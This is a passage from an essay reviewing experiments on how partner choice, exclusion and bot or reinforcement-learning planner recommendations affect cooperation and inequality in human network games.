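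Offering players links to cooperators did not help. Cooperation fell by 38 points when bots made these offers and by 29 points without bots, though with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Defectors could also accept the offers, and cooperators could not refuse the links, so cooperators gained defecting neighbours.

This supports leaving defectors, which differs from closing the circle to new partners. Players given the extra chances to leave had fewer links at first, but they then added new ones and by the last round had about as many as players in groups without bots.

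The order of these changes also seems to matter. In a second experiment, a single bot with five links joined each group of 16. It dropped neighbours who had defected and linked to players who had cooperated. It offered each cooperating neighbour a chance to leave a defector she was linked to or, if she had no defecting neighbours, a link to another cooperator. Later in the game, more than half of the bot's interventions were offers of new links, and cooperation was significantly higher than in groups without a bot. Offering new links helped here because only cooperators who had already got rid of their defecting neighbours received the offers.

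### Giving defectors cooperative neighbours

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, got good results by linking some defectors to cooperators. They trained a computer program, called a social planner, by trial and error in simulated games whose players imitated people in earlier groups. The planner then advised groups of 16 people, who played for the same stakes as in the bot experiment. After each of 15 rounds, it recommended links to make or break, which players could refuse.

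Across all conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start. In the final round, 77.7% cooperated in groups with the trained planner, compared with 42.8% in fixed networks and 57.0% with random recommendations. Another planner used a rule based on Shirado and Christakis's work to separate cooperators from defectors and then connect cooperators with each other. Cooperation fell to 61.2% under this planner, so separation did not raise cooperation as it had with the bots. This game was half as long as the one with bots, and players had no bot neighbour who always cooperated, but either difference could be irrelevant.

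The trained planner almost always recommended links between cooperators and always recommended cutting links between defectors. It sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations per round to link to a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 per round in the last four. As the game went on, it also recommended cutting more of the existing links between cooperators and defectors.

To test whether this pattern was enough to explain the result, McKee and colleagues wrote it as a simple rule. Under this rule, the probability of recommending that a mixed link be cut rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. The rule worked about as well as the trained planner in 14 further groups. The trained planner's groups also had unusually many links, so the researchers tried two planners that created dense networks without regard to who had cooperated. Cooperation fell with both, and steeply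 with the one that added as many links as possible.

The resulting networks resembled the one in Seoul, with a core almost entirely of cooperators. But defectors at the edge had a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. This might work because defectors typically need far more cooperating neighbours to start cooperating than cooperators need to continue, as Shirado, Fu and colleagues estimated in a similar game.

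In a group of 11 cooperators and five defectors where everyone is linked to everyone else, each defector sees 11 of 15 neighbours (73%) cooperating. The defector will probably go on defecting, since the estimated share of cooperating neighbours needed for an even chance of switching was 86%. If instead the cooperators keep their links to each other, the defectors cut theirs to each other, and each defector is linked to just three cooperators, then all of a defector's neighbours cooperate. Each cooperator has ten cooperating neighbours and only one or two defecting ones, so she is still far from the point where she would be likely to stop cooperating.

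A defector with few neighbours also gives up less money by switching to cooperation. With three cooperating neighbours, he earns 30 cents a round by defecting and 15 by cooperating. With 11 cooperators and four defectors as neighbours, he would earn 110 cents by defecting and 35 by cooperating.

Under the trained planner, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so those who began to cooperate did not need the threat of lower earnings. A player who cared only about money in the current round had no reason to cooperate. The defectors who switched were probably conditional cooperators who had been unlucky in their neighbours or pessimistic about them, and a closed circle would have shut them out.

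### Who ends up outside

Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2019), in *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites*, studied circles that players formed themselves. In Singapore, 384 students played in groups of 12 that started without any links. Two linked cooperators earned 3 points each, and two linked defectors lost 3 each. When a defector was linked to a cooperator, the defector gained 5 and the cooperator lost 5. In some groups, two players who had been partners for three rounds could agree to strengthen their link, which multiplied all its payoffs by two or four.

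When strengthening a link quadrupled its payoffs in a single step, players agreed to it less readily and were quicker to cut ordinary links with defectors. About eight of the 12 players per group then formed what the researchers call an elite, with more than 80% of their links strong. These players cooperated more than the rest and earned 81% of their payoffs from one another. Only four or five players per group joined the elite when strengthening doubled the payoffs or took two steps.

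Total earnings were four to five times as high as in groups that could not strengthen links. Much of this difference came from the payoffs themselves, since two cooperators earned 12 points each on a strong link instead of 3. Cooperation was also higher, but a test comparing all four conditions at once found no significant difference, so the evidence for higher cooperation is modest.

The gap in earnings between the elite and the others was also much larger than in the other conditions. That doesn't show that the elite harmed anyone, because players at the edge earned less partly because they cooperated less. The elite was also only partly closed. It scored 0.34 on a scale from 0, where members link to each other no more than chance would produce, to 1, where they link only to each other. Still, a latecomer had to keep an ordinary link for three rounds before anyone could strengthen it, and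 partners were quick to cut ordinary links.

Inequality is harder to defend when people can do nothing to get into a closed circle. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, 336 people in groups of eight played 24 rounds of a public-goods game in pairs. The experimenters randomly assigned each player either 75 or 25 units per round and a multiplier of either 1.7 or 1.3 on their contributions. Each pair split the proceeds equally. The computer assigned partners in half of the groups, and players in the other half ranked the four types of partner they could have.

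Nearly everyone wanted a rich and productive partner at first, since such a partner meant higher earnings. Two rich, productive players who contribute everything earn 127.5 units each, while two poor, unproductive players earn 32.5 each. If the two types mix, each player earns 80. The four players together earn 320 units either way, so sorting makes the rich richer without raising total earnings.

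When players could choose partners, rich, productive players were paired with their own type in 73% of rounds. Poor, unproductive players were paired with each other in 67% of rounds, although they asked for this in only 17%. Contributions held up better with partner choice than without it, but total earnings did not differ detectably. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.44 with partner choice and 0.24 without. The poorest type received 9% of all earnings with partner choice and 20% without it.

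Players in this experiment chose partners by type and could not see how a particular person had behaved, so a poor player who contributed everything each round looked the same as one who contributed nothing. It is an open question whether a good record could make up for being poor. In this game it could do so only partly, because even the most generous poor player had little to share.

### Leaving good partners too soon

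Cooperators who drop partners freely may also lose good ones. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, paired 316 participants in Jena on joint projects that could fail by bad luck. In each round, both partners decided whether to work together or alone, then how much effort to put in, from 0 to 10. If their efforts added up to $z$, the joint project succeeded with probability $\sqrt{z/22}$. Partners learned whether it had succeeded but never saw each other's effort. Two partners who each put in 5 would fail about a third of the time, and each might suspect the other of putting in too little.

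Participants earned an average of 7.9 units per round when they could not leave a joint project, and 7.1 or 7.2 when they could leave and working alone was fairly attractive. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015) report in their working paper on the experiment, *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, that the joint projects that survived were no more productive than the ones people could not leave, so exit was not weeding out bad partnerships.

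In the three conditions where working alone paid reasonably well, 158 of the 178 departures came from people who expected enough effort from their partner to make staying worthwhile. But they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave by 20 to 29 percentage points. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that many left because they feared their partner would leave.

This harm depends on players not being able to see what a partner did. In Seoul, players saw every defection, so a cooperator following Quit-for-Tat could not mistake bad luck for cheating. People who left in Jena also had to work alone, whereas players in network games could replace a partner. But where cooperation is hard to observe, making partners harder to leave can help. Similarly, the University of Oldenburg's *Safe havens for cooperation* describes a model in which contributors who leave uncooperative surroundings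 too quickly lower cooperation overall.

People may also care less about partners they can easily replace. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, models someone whose partner may become unavailable, through injury or bankruptcy for example. Helping costs $a$ and raises the partner's chance of remaining available from $w$ to $w + \Delta w$. If the partner is lost anyway, a replacement turns up with probability $f$. When $b - c$ is the gain from each round of mutual cooperation and nobody sees the help, it pays only if

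$$(1-f)\,\frac{\Delta w}{1-w}\,(b-c) > a.$$

Suppose each round is worth 2, the partner has an 80% chance of remaining available, and help raises that to 90%. If the partner cannot be replaced, spending up to 1 on help is worthwhile. With a 75% chance of a replacement, the limit falls to 0.25. So when nobody is watching, members of a closed circle have more reason to help each other, because they cannot easily find new partners. Visible help is usually different, because others may refuse to cooperate with someone they saw abandoning a partner. A large circle may weaken the motive to help unseen, since a member with six good partners has less to lose if one of them leaves.

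### When closing the circle helps

The experiments with bots and planners suggest that timing matters a great deal. Cooperators need to be able to leave persistent defectors from the start, but refusing all newcomers early on would exclude many people who are about to cooperate. In Seoul, at least 32 of the 80 players who cooperated with all their partners in round 16 had not done so in round 1, so a circle that closed after the first round would have excluded at least two fifths of its eventual members.

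A circle of cooperators that closes late in the game shuts out fewer players who would have started cooperating, and those players would have had fewer rounds left in which to help the group. A late convert may also be cooperating only to gain good partners and defect on them in the last round. That is a reason for caution when players know the game lasts 20 rounds, but much less of one when nobody knows when it will end. The trained planner also recommended fewer links between cooperators and defectors over time, although its players did not know how many rounds were left, perhaps because players who still defected late in the game had shown that cooperative neighbours would not change them.

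Exclusion can encourage cooperation only if excluded people can rejoin by cooperating. *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (2021) reports an experiment in which they could. Participants played the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if others cooperate too. Players excluded those who did not cooperate, the excluded players changed their behaviour, and the others let them back in. Few exclusions were necessary. The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case because someone who has just rejoined can gain by defecting again.

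Cooperators may also have to approach outsiders first. Zhu found that defectors who took longer to decide were more likely to cooperate in the next round. Defectors who took about 2.7 times as long had 44% higher odds of switching. But slower defectors were less willing than faster ones to accept new links, including links to cooperators. So cooperators who wait for outsiders to approach them will disproportionately meet the defectors least likely to change.

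A player whom everyone refuses has no chance to show that they would cooperate. In Seoul, cooperators would have lost little by giving such players a chance. A cooperator with five good partners in a low-cost session would have lost 39.6 of her 305 points in one round by trying a sixth who defected. If she had done this every fifth round and the newcomer had always defected, she would have lost about 8 points a round on average. If all 17 cooperators in one such session had done this, they would have given three or four outsiders a trial each round.
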